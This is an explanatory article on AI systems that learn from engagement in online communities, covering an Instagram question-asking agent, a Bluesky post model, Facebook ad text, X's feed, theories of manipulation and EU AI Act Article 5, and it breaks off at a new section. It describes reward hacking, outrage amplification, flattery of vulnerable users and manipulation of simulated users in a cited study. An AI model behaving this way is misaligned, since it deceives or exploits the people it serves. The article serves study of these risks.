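# AI Agents That Learn Inside Online Communities: Manipulation, Amplification, Polarisation and Their Detection

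## How an AI agent learns from an online community

An online community is a group of people who post, reply to and vote on one another's messages through a shared platform. Some AI systems in these communities decide which posts each member sees and in what order. Others write posts for people or companies to publish, and others run their own accounts and talk to members directly. Many of these systems learn from how members react. Their developers record clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, together called engagement. They then turn this record into a number and adjust the software to increase it.

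Engagement is difficult to learn from because it depends on people, and people change. A system can earn more replies by posting better things, but it may also earn them by making its readers angrier or easier to please. Research deals mostly with four possible harms. Manipulation is influence that works around a person's judgement. Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets under one ranking compared with a stated alternative, and it matters most when the posts that gain are hostile or false. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing political group. False consensus is an appearance of wide, independent agreement produced by accounts that are not independent. The evidence on these harms comes from simulations, measurements in real communities and proofs about incentives, and a result of one type often does not carry over to another.

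Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error. An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its state at each choice is the set of facts about the situation that the choice can depend on. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is the number that training is meant to increase. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action in each state.

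### A question-asking agent on Instagram

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, built an agent that closely fits these definitions. It posted questions under strangers' public photographs on Instagram and used the answers to get better at recognising what photographs contain. They built it because image-recognition software learns from pictures that people have labelled, and labelling is dull work. The ImageNet collection, for example, needed 14 million labels. An older technique called active learning reduces the number of labels needed by picking the most useful pictures to ask about, but it assumes that somebody will always answer, and people on Instagram have no reason to.

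The state, in this case, was a newly sampled photograph together with the answer, if any, to the agent's previous question. Krishna and colleagues also counted the data gathered so far and the current version of the recognition model as part of the state, since what is worth asking depends on what the model already knows. An action was a question in English, such as "What material is the counter?" The reward combined two terms:

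R = α·R_interaction + (1 − α)·R_knowledge, with α between 0 and 1

R_interaction scores how likely people are to answer a question. The researchers' software parsed the response to each question and marked the exchange as positive if it contained new information and negative if it did not or if nobody replied. A classifier trained on those marks then gave each proposed question a score between 0 and 1. R_knowledge scores how much the answer would help, based on the recognition model's uncertainty. If the model has rarely seen deer, its uncertainty is high when one appears, so a question about the deer scores higher. That increase shrinks as answers accumulate.

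An example with invented scores shows how α affects which question the agent asks. Suppose a question about the colour of a shirt scores 0.9 for interaction and 0.1 for knowledge, "Is that a bear?" scores 0.6 and 0.8, and a question about whether a tool suits left-handed people scores 0.05 and 0.9. When α is 0.5, the totals are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.475, so the agent asks about the bear. When α is 1, only the interaction score counts, so it asks about the shirt. When α is 0, only the knowledge score counts, so it asks about the tool and hardly anyone responds.

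Krishna and colleagues trained the agent's policy to maximise the expected sum of these rewards over time. Searching through every possible English sentence would have taken far more attempts than people would put up with, so they first trained a separate network to compress realistic human questions into a small space of codes. The policy chose a code, and a decoder that stayed fixed throughout the deployment turned it into words. As a side effect, the agent could only say things that resembled ordinary human questions.

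The process ran in a cycle. The agent posted questions, and the parser sorted the responses. Periodically, the researchers' software retrained the recognition model and the interaction classifier and updated the policy, which changed the questions the agent asked next.

### What the field experiment found

The agent ran for eight months and made 236,000 interactions. The share of its questions that drew an informative reply rose from 22% at the start to 33% at the end. Krishna and colleagues also paid people to reword the questions to attract more answers while keeping the meaning, and 37% of those versions drew an informative reply. The agent thus closed most of the gap between its starting rate and the rate people achieved.

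Recognition accuracy rose from 18.13% to 39.44% on a test set of 50,104 social media images with questions and answers. This is a relative gain of about 118%, though the abstract gives 112%. The same number of labels from existing datasets raised accuracy only from 11.24% to 17.45%. The comparison somewhat favors the agent because the test images also came from social media, but it shows that the replies contained information the older datasets lacked.

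Three other agents ran alongside, and they are the more instructive part of the experiment for anyone interested in incentives.

| Agent | Reward | Informative replies at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Replies and knowledge | 33% | Accuracy reached 39.44% |
| Knowledge only | Knowledge | 12.3% | Longer, harder questions; accuracy levelled off at 31.4% |
| Replies only | Replies | Highest of the four | Narrowed to easy questions about time and colour; recognition did not improve |
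| Baseline without the compressed question space | Both, plus a term for grammatical output | 6% | Incoherent questions; researchers halted it |

One sentence in the paper swaps the two low response rates, giving 6% for the knowledge-only agent and 12.3% for the baseline, but the rest of the text contradicts this. Krishna and colleagues write that they stopped the baseline when its response rate fell to 6%, and later give 12.3% for the knowledge-only agent, which posted 274,893 questions and got about 30,000 answers.

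The baseline failed because of a feedback loop. It could use any words, so it produced nonsense while exploring, people stopped replying, and it then had too few replies to learn what a sensible question looked like. The knowledge-only agent failed because it asked people for information without considering whether they would want to answer. The agent rewarded only for replies got more answers than any of the others, but it did so by asking questions like "What color is the shirt?", which taught the recognition model almost nothing.

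That last result is a mild case of a general pattern, in which a policy rewarded for replies learns whatever gets them most easily with the actions available. Here the agent could post only short, vetted questions about people's own pictures, and the easiest way to get replies was to ask boring ones. For an agent free to write anything about any subject, the easiest way might be different.

Even the full agent drifted in the same direction, though less far. The researchers sorted its questions into 21 categories and compared the start of the deployment with the end. The agent had moved towards questions about materials, colours and whether something was present, and away from questions about counting, actions and "why".

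### When a reply means that a question was welcome

Krishna and colleagues interpret the rising reply rate as evidence that the agent had learned the community's norms, writing that a higher rate of informative replies "implies a greater understanding of implicit social norms". Much of the safety of such a system depends on this inference, because if people reply more to behaviour the community welcomes, an agent that maximises replies will tend to behave well.

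Answering a stranger's question about one's kitchen counter on Instagram takes a little effort and brings no benefit, so it is reasonable to infer that someone who answers was probably at least willing. The parser also supported this inference because it looked for an answer to the question, so the agent got no reward for a bare insult.

The inference is still loose, partly because silence is ambiguous. If someone didn't reply, the classifier received an empty string and counted it as the same kind of failure, whether the person found the question creepy or never saw it. At the end of the deployment, two thirds of questions still went without an informative reply, and the reply rate doesn't measure how many of those people were irritated. A question that mildly annoys many people but charms a few can score higher than one that everyone finds acceptable but hardly anyone answers.

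A second weakness is that people also reply to correct a mistake. *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), Stanford HAI's account of the project, gives an example. If the agent asks "What type of animal is that?", people might ignore it or answer sarcastically. If it asks "Is that a dog I see?", someone is more likely to reply that it is a deer. This correction is harmless, but the wrong guess prompted it, and the reward doesn't distinguish a sincere guess from bait. Training would therefore favour wrong guesses if they reliably brought more answers.

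Inferring that people like the posts they reply to fails badly when they reply because they object. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the personal values of 715 American users of X and compared them with the values expressed in the posts those users saw and reacted to. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers explained that people engage with plenty of posts that match their values, mostly by liking them, but often reply to posts that clash with their beliefs. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the researchers concluded that X's ranking software learned more from them than from the far more common likes.

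The study is observational, and its data are from September and October 2024. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said publicly in August 2026 that the software no longer favours replies in this way. Bier also conceded that the component that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. X responded by giving predicted replies fifteen times more weight when the post came from a friend, in effect using the relationship between two people as a clue to why one was answering the other.

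Michael Bernstein worked on both the Instagram agent and the X study. In Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), he says that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that "the platforms misinterpret it all as a kind of desire". The two projects are consistent, because a reply is good evidence that someone welcomed a neutral question about their own photograph but poor evidence that they welcomed a post about a politician they cannot stand. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the posts that tend to draw engagement from the posts they thought an ideal feed should put first. A count of replies loses that distinction, and a system that learns from the count can recover it only from other information, such as the content of the reply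 or a direct question to the person.

Krishna and colleagues reported no manipulation by their agent, and they had taken precautions. Every question opened with the words "We are a computer science research project", which also appeared on the agent's profile. Crowd workers checked each question before it was posted and blocked anything offensive or rude. After 48 hours, the team sent each person a direct message that said the answers would help improve an AI agent and offered to leave their response out. A university ethics board had approved the protocol. The opening line did not mention AI, but the team separately tested whether identifying the agent as an AI changed the response rate and found no statistical difference.

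Other features of the design also protected people, though that was not their purpose. The agent learned from a very large number of people but had only one contact with each, so it could not gradually influence anyone. The next photograph was chosen at random, so making one person angrier or more talkative would barely increase later reward. User tampering, which means changing users' opinions or tastes to collect more reward afterwards, requires a system that interacts with the same people again. Strangers also could not start a conversation with the agent. Stanford HAI contrasts this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that soon began posting antisocial messages it had learned from users, and points out that nobody could organise a similar attack on an agent that picks its own respondents.

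However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the agent affected people. It measured only the reply rate and recognition accuracy, which would not show a change in what somebody believed or felt after reading the question.

### Walter, a model that imitates successful posts

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe Walter, a small language model that writes posts about news articles in the style of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Walter learned from what happened after other people posted, whereas the Instagram agent learned from what happened after its own actions.

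Krishnan and Evans chose articles first and then collected existing Bluesky posts that linked to them, which gave them several people's attempts at the same task. They scored each old post as follows:

score = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes − the author's baseline

The baseline is the author's average on recent posts with links, normally the last five. Take an invented case: a post with 5 reposts, 3 replies and 18 likes, by someone whose link posts usually score 20. It gets 45 + 12 + 18 − 20, or 55. The scores of all the old posts are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and that rescaled score serves as the post's weight, w. When Walter writes a new post y, its main reward is

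R(y) = the largest value, over all old posts y′, of similarity(y, y′) × w(y′)

Similarity here is a standard measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The software turns each text into a list of 384 numbers and compares the lists. Walter scores well when its draft closely resembles at least one post that did unusually well for its author. Krishnan and Evans chose the maximum rather than an average so that one strong match with a very successful post dominates the score. The software then subtracts penalties for faults such as copying the prompt or repeating phrases.

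The doubts about replies on X all apply to this rule too, and it has some problems of its own. A reply counts four points whether it says "great find" or "you should be ashamed", whereas the Instagram parser at least looked for an answer. Subtracting an author's average does not put large and small accounts on the same scale. A popular account's posts vary by hundreds of points and a small account's by a handful, so the highest weights will tend to go to popular accounts. Resemblance in meaning is also partly resemblance in topic, so a draft about the same event as a viral post will score well even if it lacks whatever made people share the original.

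The rule also does not reward accuracy. Krishnan and Evans show several versions of a post about an article headlined "DoorDash to Buy Deliveroo in $3.9 Billion Deal". The version they present as most engaging compares the sum to buying 3.9 billion cookies. It also wrongly says that Deliveroo made the offer to DoorDash. The untrained model had made the same error, and training did not reward correcting it.

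The training process is better documented than the quality of the results. Krishnan and Evans list "gaming and clickbait" as the outcome of a first reward built on engagement alone. In an early run of 347 steps, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps before its drafts began to converge. After step 100, all eight drafts in each batch were identical, consisting only of the article's title and a link. The training method compares each draft's reward with the batch average, so when all eight drafts are identical they get the same reward and the model stops learning. The bland template also avoided the penalties, which at that stage were large enough to outweigh the positive rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the system scores acceptably on the reward formula in a way its designers did not intend.

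Krishnan and Evans tested the model on six prompts before and after training. The share of complete posts rose from 67% to 100%, and a rating of "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5. They describe these figures as qualitative observations on a small sample. Walter did not post to Bluesky, so nobody has measured whether its posts draw more engagement than other users' posts. Krishnan and Evans had yet to collect independent human ratings, compare the model with simpler methods, or test which parts of the reward made a difference. Walter shows that a hobbyist's computer can train a model on a community's past reactions in about twenty minutes, but whether the community would react as predicted is unknown.

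### Three kinds of system

Walter and the question-asking agent on Instagram can do different things to a community. Most research on learning from engagement concerns one of three kinds of system.

A feed-ranking system's action is to choose which posts each member sees and in what order. One example is X's, whose code the company has released. According to the documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm*, the software gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the platform, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each in various ways, and ranks them by a weighted combination of those predictions. A ranker can only choose among posts people have already written, but it selects nearly everything each member reads.

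A post-writing model produces the text. Walter is one, and so is AdLlama, which Meta uses to suggest wordings to Facebook advertisers. Such a model can produce text that no member would have written. Usually a person or company decides whether to publish it, which provides some check, though whoever decides may want clicks too.

An AI participant is a software-run account that posts or replies as a member of the community, openly or not. The Instagram agent did so openly. A participant chooses whom to address as well as what to say, and people can reply. If it stays, it can build a history with particular members, which the Instagram agent never did.

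In practice, an AI participant is not fully separate from the ranking software that shows its posts to people. If both learn from engagement, each adapts to the other.

### Three ways of learning

How a system learns is a separate matter from what kind it is, and it determines how quickly any bad habit can take hold.

The Instagram agent learned from live replies. It acted, people responded, and their responses changed its policy, which it then used with more people. This cycle can be fast: Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has described turning user interactions into reward signals and releasing a new version of its model every five hours. Live learning also involves exploration, in which an agent deliberately tries actions whose results are unknown, and in a community it tries them on people.

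An agent can be retrained on logs of past engagement, as Walter was. The best-measured example is AdLlama, described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took pairs of old advertisements that differed only in wording and trained a model to predict which of each pair had the higher click-through rate (clicks as a share of views). They then trained AdLlama to write text that this model scored highly, with penalties for excessive length and for straying too far from the original language model. In a ten-week randomised trial with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate of roughly 3.3%, against 3.1% for those whose assistant had only learned to imitate good advertisements. This relative gain of 6.7% was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

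That is a modest effect, but it is a real one, measured on actual users of Facebook, which is more than can be said for Walter. The trial measured clicks and did not address why people clicked. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a single round of offline learning. They suggest that feeding the results of AdLlama's own advertisements back into training would let it adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some. Repeated often enough, retraining on logs turns into a slow version of live learning. (Some developers skip the human audience at the training stage and use language models that play the part of readers.)

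The third way is to publish several versions, keep the ones that do best, and drop the rest. Meta's advertising system also does this. An advertiser can select up to five wordings, and the delivery software shows the better-performing ones more often. The models themselves don't have to change. If an operator runs ten fixed AI accounts with different personalities and keeps the two with the most followers, the group will drift towards whatever the audience rewards about as surely as one account that learns. Someone who inspected only how each model was trained would find nothing wrong, because the learning happens when the operator chooses which accounts to keep.

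### What a community adds

The programmers who use Cursor all contribute to the same model, but they mostly do not see one another use it. If the model learned to flatter them, it would flatter each of them separately. Members of an online community see each other's behaviour, which changes the problem in at least three ways.

Most importantly, communities have norms, which people infer from what they see. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, describes an experiment in which people with engagement-ranked feeds thought their network strongly disliked the other political side. They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic language than it was. Brady, one of the researchers, suspects this is because readers see the fights attached to toxic posts and take them as a sign of disapproval. Whatever the explanation, the ranking changed how people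 saw their own community. This complicates the idea of an agent that simply learns the local norms. The Instagram agent was one account among a vast number and could treat norms as fixed. A system that reaches most of a community's members helps produce the evidence from which they infer what is normal, so it may learn norms it helped create.

Likes in an online community are public, so a like on a post gives the agent a training signal and also shows later readers that someone approved. Because earlier reactions can influence later ones, a thousand likes may represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. An agent that learns from the total will still count them as independent, and so will many readers.

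An agent can also affect people who never encountered it, through those who did. These effects are called spillovers. For example, a member reads a provocative post by an AI account, gets angry, and writes something angry that a friend sees. Spillovers make an agent's total effect larger or smaller than the sum of its effects on the people it reached directly. They also undermine the usual way of measuring that effect. Jiang and colleagues could randomly assign advertisers to one model or the other and compare the two groups. But in a community where members talk to each other, some of the agent's influence reaches the comparison group, so the difference between the groups is no longer the effect of having the agent there.

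## When influencing people counts as manipulation

Any system that writes or ranks posts influences the people who read them, and much of that influence is harmless or even useful. A definition of manipulation should cover only the influence people have reason to object to. A reasonable starting definition is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about what that involves, and it is even harder to tell when a trained system does it.

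### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Most philosophical accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, according to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last updated March 2026).

Taken literally, bypassing reason means causing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly anything we ordinarily call manipulation works that way. The target of a guilt trip, for example, is thinking the whole time. A weaker version of the idea has had more influence on writing about technology. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits deception and framing tricks well, but it fits nagging and peer pressure badly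 because they are hard not to notice. Extending the definition to every non-rational influence would make it too broad, since it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

The trickery account extends the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters little for the choice. The standard example is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Noggle's account suits social media because it covers anger and attention as well as belief. However, it can miss manipulation by pressure, since a teenager may nag a parent into buying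 a new phone without causing any false belief or misplaced feeling.

The pressure account is strongest in that gap. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor would otherwise be upset. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way, so their account supplements the trickery account more than it competes with it. Joel Rudinow had already combined the two accounts in 1978, defining manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. Others have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

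In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden, using the example of a Twitter feed. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radical accounts she follows want to stir up her emotions, and she believes that the ranking software favours posts that do so. She still comes away from Twitter resenting the left more than before. She seems to be a victim of manipulation, even though nothing important is hidden from her. Klenk also points out an odd consequence of requiring manipulation to be hidden: a trick would not count as manipulation if the target saw through it, so whether someone had acted manipulatively would depend on how alert the target was.

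Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals any reasons for it. The word "careless" misled people, because many manipulators plan meticulously. Klenk therefore calls it the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and sycophancy

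*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion mainly by awareness. When people know about an attempt to influence them, it is persuasion if they meaningfully assent and coercion if they do not. By this definition, Marianne would be a victim of coercion, although nobody has taken any options away from her. The paper also gives a better definition of coercion, which is reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. A moderation bot that threatens to ban a member for refusing to delete a post is coercing that member, whose reasoning may be unimpaired.

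Deception means intentionally giving someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use only true statements. For example, someone who wants you to miss a flight can tell you about recent plane crashes.

Recent definitions of manipulation written for AI still differ on whether the target must lack awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines it as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Marianne's case fits the second definition much better than the first.

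Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, such as praising a weak post or agreeing with a mistaken opinion. It overlaps only partly with manipulation, which depends on how the words affect the listener. A chatbot might agree with everybody because of its training, without steering anyone towards anything. Flattery becomes manipulative when it makes someone easier to influence. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), researchers instructed language models to lead simulated users towards bad decisions, and the models used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. When one simulated user was debating whether to report unethical behaviour at work, the agent began by complimenting the user's father.

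The distinction becomes less clear when approval is itself the reward. If an agent gets a point for every like, its flattery only has to win likes and doesn't need to serve a further goal.

### Four tests for a trained system

Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that no designer wanted. They identify incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four properties that existing definitions combine in different ways, but they do not settle on one definition.

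A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Formally, there must be a causal path from the system's action to its reward that runs through something about the person, such as a belief or a habit. The incentive grows when the system can influence people easily and when its reward covers a long period, because effects such as addiction to a feed take time to develop. Incentive is the easiest property to check in advance, because an auditor can often look for such a path before the system has any users. But the auditor needs to know about the whole training process, not just the reward formula, because a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and web pages. Someone also has to decide which variables to include in the causal analysis, and there is no agreed way to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs.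 An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because a system with too little data or training may never discover which behaviour raises its reward.

Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They do not imply that the system is conscious. They also discuss a more detailed definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it has other actions available, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is difficult to verify in a language model because the model has no separate, readable record of what it expects to happen.

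A behavioural check avoids some of that difficulty. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a community stops answering provocative questions while the agent continues to train. If the agent switches from provocation to whatever now brings replies, it was using provocation as a means of getting them. If it keeps provoking people, it may only have been repeating a habit from its training data. The check is weak, since almost any competent learning agent would pass it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues offer a stricter formal account based on an agent's reasons for choosing its actions, but they acknowledge that no theory of intention for AI agents is universally accepted.

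Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask them, but the answers are unreliable because users may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it changed them can prompt them to say it did. A rougher method is to measure how well people understand the system, assuming that the better they understand it, the less it can influence them without their knowledge. It is also unclear what people would need to know. Readers can learn from an AI label that software wrote a post, but not that the software chose those words because similar ones had worked on people like them.

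The remaining property, harm, requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. In one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Researchers can measure changes in mood or opinion, but they cannot observe the same person's life without the system. Using the person's starting point as the baseline is a mistake, because people change anyway and some changes are good for them. Estimating how they would have changed without the system is better, but "without the system" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Even with a perfect estimate, people would still disagree about whether the change was bad.

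### Four cases

The table applies these tests to four invented systems. Its entries are judgements about typical versions of each.

| System | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that learns provocative questions get more replies | Yes | Yes, if provocation follows what earns replies | Partial | Usually small per person |
| Feed that slowly raises a user's interest in politics | Yes, if reward includes later engagement | Hard to establish | High | Disputed |
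| Labelled AI account that wins arguments honestly | Yes, if reward depends on changing minds | Probably | Low | None evident |
| Agent that flatters only lonely users | Yes | Likely, given the selectivity | Partial | Possible dependence |

The provocative agent is what the reply-seeking agent on Instagram might have become if it had been free to write anything. People who answer it know they are annoyed, but they probably don't know that a system chose the wording because annoyance gets replies. On the trickery account, the agent manipulates people when it stirs up anger that the facts do not support. A blunt question about a real scandal may provoke justified anger, whereas a dull question reworded to annoy people does not. Both earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer the agent towards the honest kind.

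The political feed is harder to judge. If a user's interest in politics rises from 20 to 50 on a 100-point scale during an election year, but would have reached 40 without the feed, then the feed caused only 10 points of the 30-point rise. Neither number shows whether the feed's effect was bad. The user may have become better informed, and every post may have been true.

Some researchers would call any intentional influence on preferences manipulation, regardless of harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn software that orders maths exercises to help students learn, and that people can consent to influence by asking for it. They suggest asking users what they want from a system beforehand and whether they approve of the change afterwards. A user who asked to follow the election has little to complain about. The case for manipulation is much stronger if the feed cultivated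 the interest only because political users click more and the user never wanted it. (When a change in someone's preferences is legitimate is a larger problem, which matters most for designing better objectives.)

The honest AI account has an incentive to change minds and probably intends to, so incentive and intent cannot be enough for manipulation. By most definitions the account is persuading people, provided it doesn't mislead them by leaving things out. A list of recent plane crashes, for example, can be true and still mislead readers about the safety of flying. On the indifference view, the account may still be acting manipulatively. Suppose the developers rewarded it only for changing minds, and it argues honestly because honest arguments worked best in this community. Nothing in its training favoured revealing reasons to people, and the same training would have taught it to use tricks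 if those had worked better. Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being a victim of manipulation, so the account may be acting manipulatively even though its readers got good arguments and lost nothing.

Flattering only lonely users is the clearest case of the four. It fits Rudinow's idea of playing on a supposed weakness, and if the praise is undeserved, it is also trickery. The selectivity is evidence of intent in the behavioural sense, because a model that had only copied a flattering tone would probably use it with everyone. The users who are flattered don't see that others aren't. Some may feel better for the attention, so harm is not certain. However, the agent is rewarded for continued contact, not for reducing loneliness, so it could easily keep users in contact without making them less lonely.

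### Whether manipulation requires intent

The argument that a system can manipulate people without intending to has five steps:

1. Training strengthens behaviour that raises a system's reward.
2. Some behaviour raises reward by working around people's judgement, for example by provoking anger that the facts do not justify.
3. Training can therefore produce a system that regularly works around people's judgement, although nobody designed it to do so.
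4. Influence that regularly works around people's judgement is manipulation, whatever state of mind lies behind it.
5. So a system can manipulate people without intending to.

The first three steps are fairly secure, since they require only that some systems could find such behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase purchases, votes for a candidate or time on the platform. The algorithm could easily end up with a set that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. X's experience with ragebait suggests that something similar happens in practice, though nobody measured how much of the anger was unjustified.

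Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Many definitions explicitly include intention, with good reason. A pothole that makes a driver swerve changes the driver's behaviour without manipulating anyone. On this view, the same is true of a ranking algorithm, and if anyone is manipulating users, it is the company that built it. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a position of this kind, in which people who call algorithms manipulative are speaking loosely about the designers behind them.

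One reply is that human manipulators often lack the intention too. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Small children can also be manipulative before they can make complicated plans.

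These examples show that people can manipulate others without consciously planning to. They do not establish the fourth step, because Joan and the children still want something. Klenk's definition also includes an aim. If wanting something requires a mind, neither the examples nor the definition shows that an algorithm can manipulate.

A better reply is that a trained system can have something that functions like an aim. If an agent's questions become more provocative because provocation earned replies, and would become gentler if gentleness earned more, then their effect on people explains the agent's behaviour. This is not true of the pothole. The fourth step should therefore be weaker: influence that regularly bypasses people's judgement is manipulation when the system uses it because it works, whether or not the system is conscious. This also excludes accidents, such as an agent trying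 a nasty question once while exploring and never repeating it. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition with no role for intent would count such accidents as manipulation.

Someone who thinks that only conscious beings can have intentions will still refuse to call an AI's influence "manipulation". The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggests calling it "manipulation-like" instead. The change of name leaves the people being influenced no better off, and a researcher would look for the same evidence. The choice of word matters more for assigning blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible however we describe their systems. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts could treat AI conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes without giving AI systems personhood or moral standing, and that this would preserve human responsibility.

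### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. It applies to companies that put such a system on the market or into service and to organisations that use one. They breach it only if the system uses one of three types of technique, the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (text dated February 2025) explains how the Commission interprets each condition.

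The ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission says that it applies to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. In its guidelines, the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on how a system can learn manipulation from its training data, and adds that a system can also learn to game human feedback. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, provided that the company took appropriate precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. The Commission also includes influence that people notice but cannot resist, so Marianne's awareness would not rule out a breach.

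The required distortion occurs when someone's ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired, leading them to decide something they would not otherwise have decided. It can be the technique's objective or only its effect. Regulators normally consider an average member of the targeted group. If the manipulation is personalised, they may consider particular individuals instead, which matters for an agent that flatters only some of its users.

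Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission's examples include a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could contribute to suicide. An agent that flatters lonely people could fall under the ban if its effects were that serious. The honest AI account's persuasion would normally be lawful, and an evening of arguing with the provocative agent would rarely cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness.

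The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities enforce it and can act on complaints from the public. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are severe.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones many obligations for high-risk systems, which are separate from the manipulation ban. It also adds prohibitions to Article 5 on nudification apps and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The change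 to enforcement may be more relevant to online communities. When negotiators reached the deal, the Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* that its AI Office would get stronger powers over certain AI systems, including those embedded in very large online platforms.

### Small effects on many people

Article 5(1)(a) can cover slow harm and harm to groups. It refers to distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons", and the European Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time and may not be apparent at first. Regulators can act before harm occurs if it is reasonably likely. The Commission also understands distortion to include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, so the ban could cover a gradual change in someone's views.

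The Commission says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. This standard is difficult to apply when harm is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a feed raises each member's chance of posting an insult in a given week from 2% to 3%. In a community of 100,000 people, about 1,000 more people would post insults every week, which could change what the community is like. Yet the average member would behave almost exactly as before, and it would be hard to argue that the feed had appreciably impaired that person's ability to make decisions.

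A regulator could instead look at the people who were insulted, because the ban covers harm to someone other than the person whose behaviour the system distorts. If the extra insults fell on a few members and drove one of them to a breakdown, the harm would be significant. However, the regulator would still have to show that the system had appreciably impaired the judgement of the people who posted the insults, and trace the harm back through them to the feed. A slow rise in hostility fits the test poorly if nobody is badly harmed and the feed distorted no identifiable decision, even if the community as a whole is clearly worse off.

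## Why a reward for engagement can make it pay to change people

An agent rewarded for clicks gets the same reward per click whether it finds posts that suit people or changes people so that they click more. Whether changing people increases its total reward depends on how easily they change and how much more they click afterwards. A small example shows that it also depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

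### Thirty posts for one user

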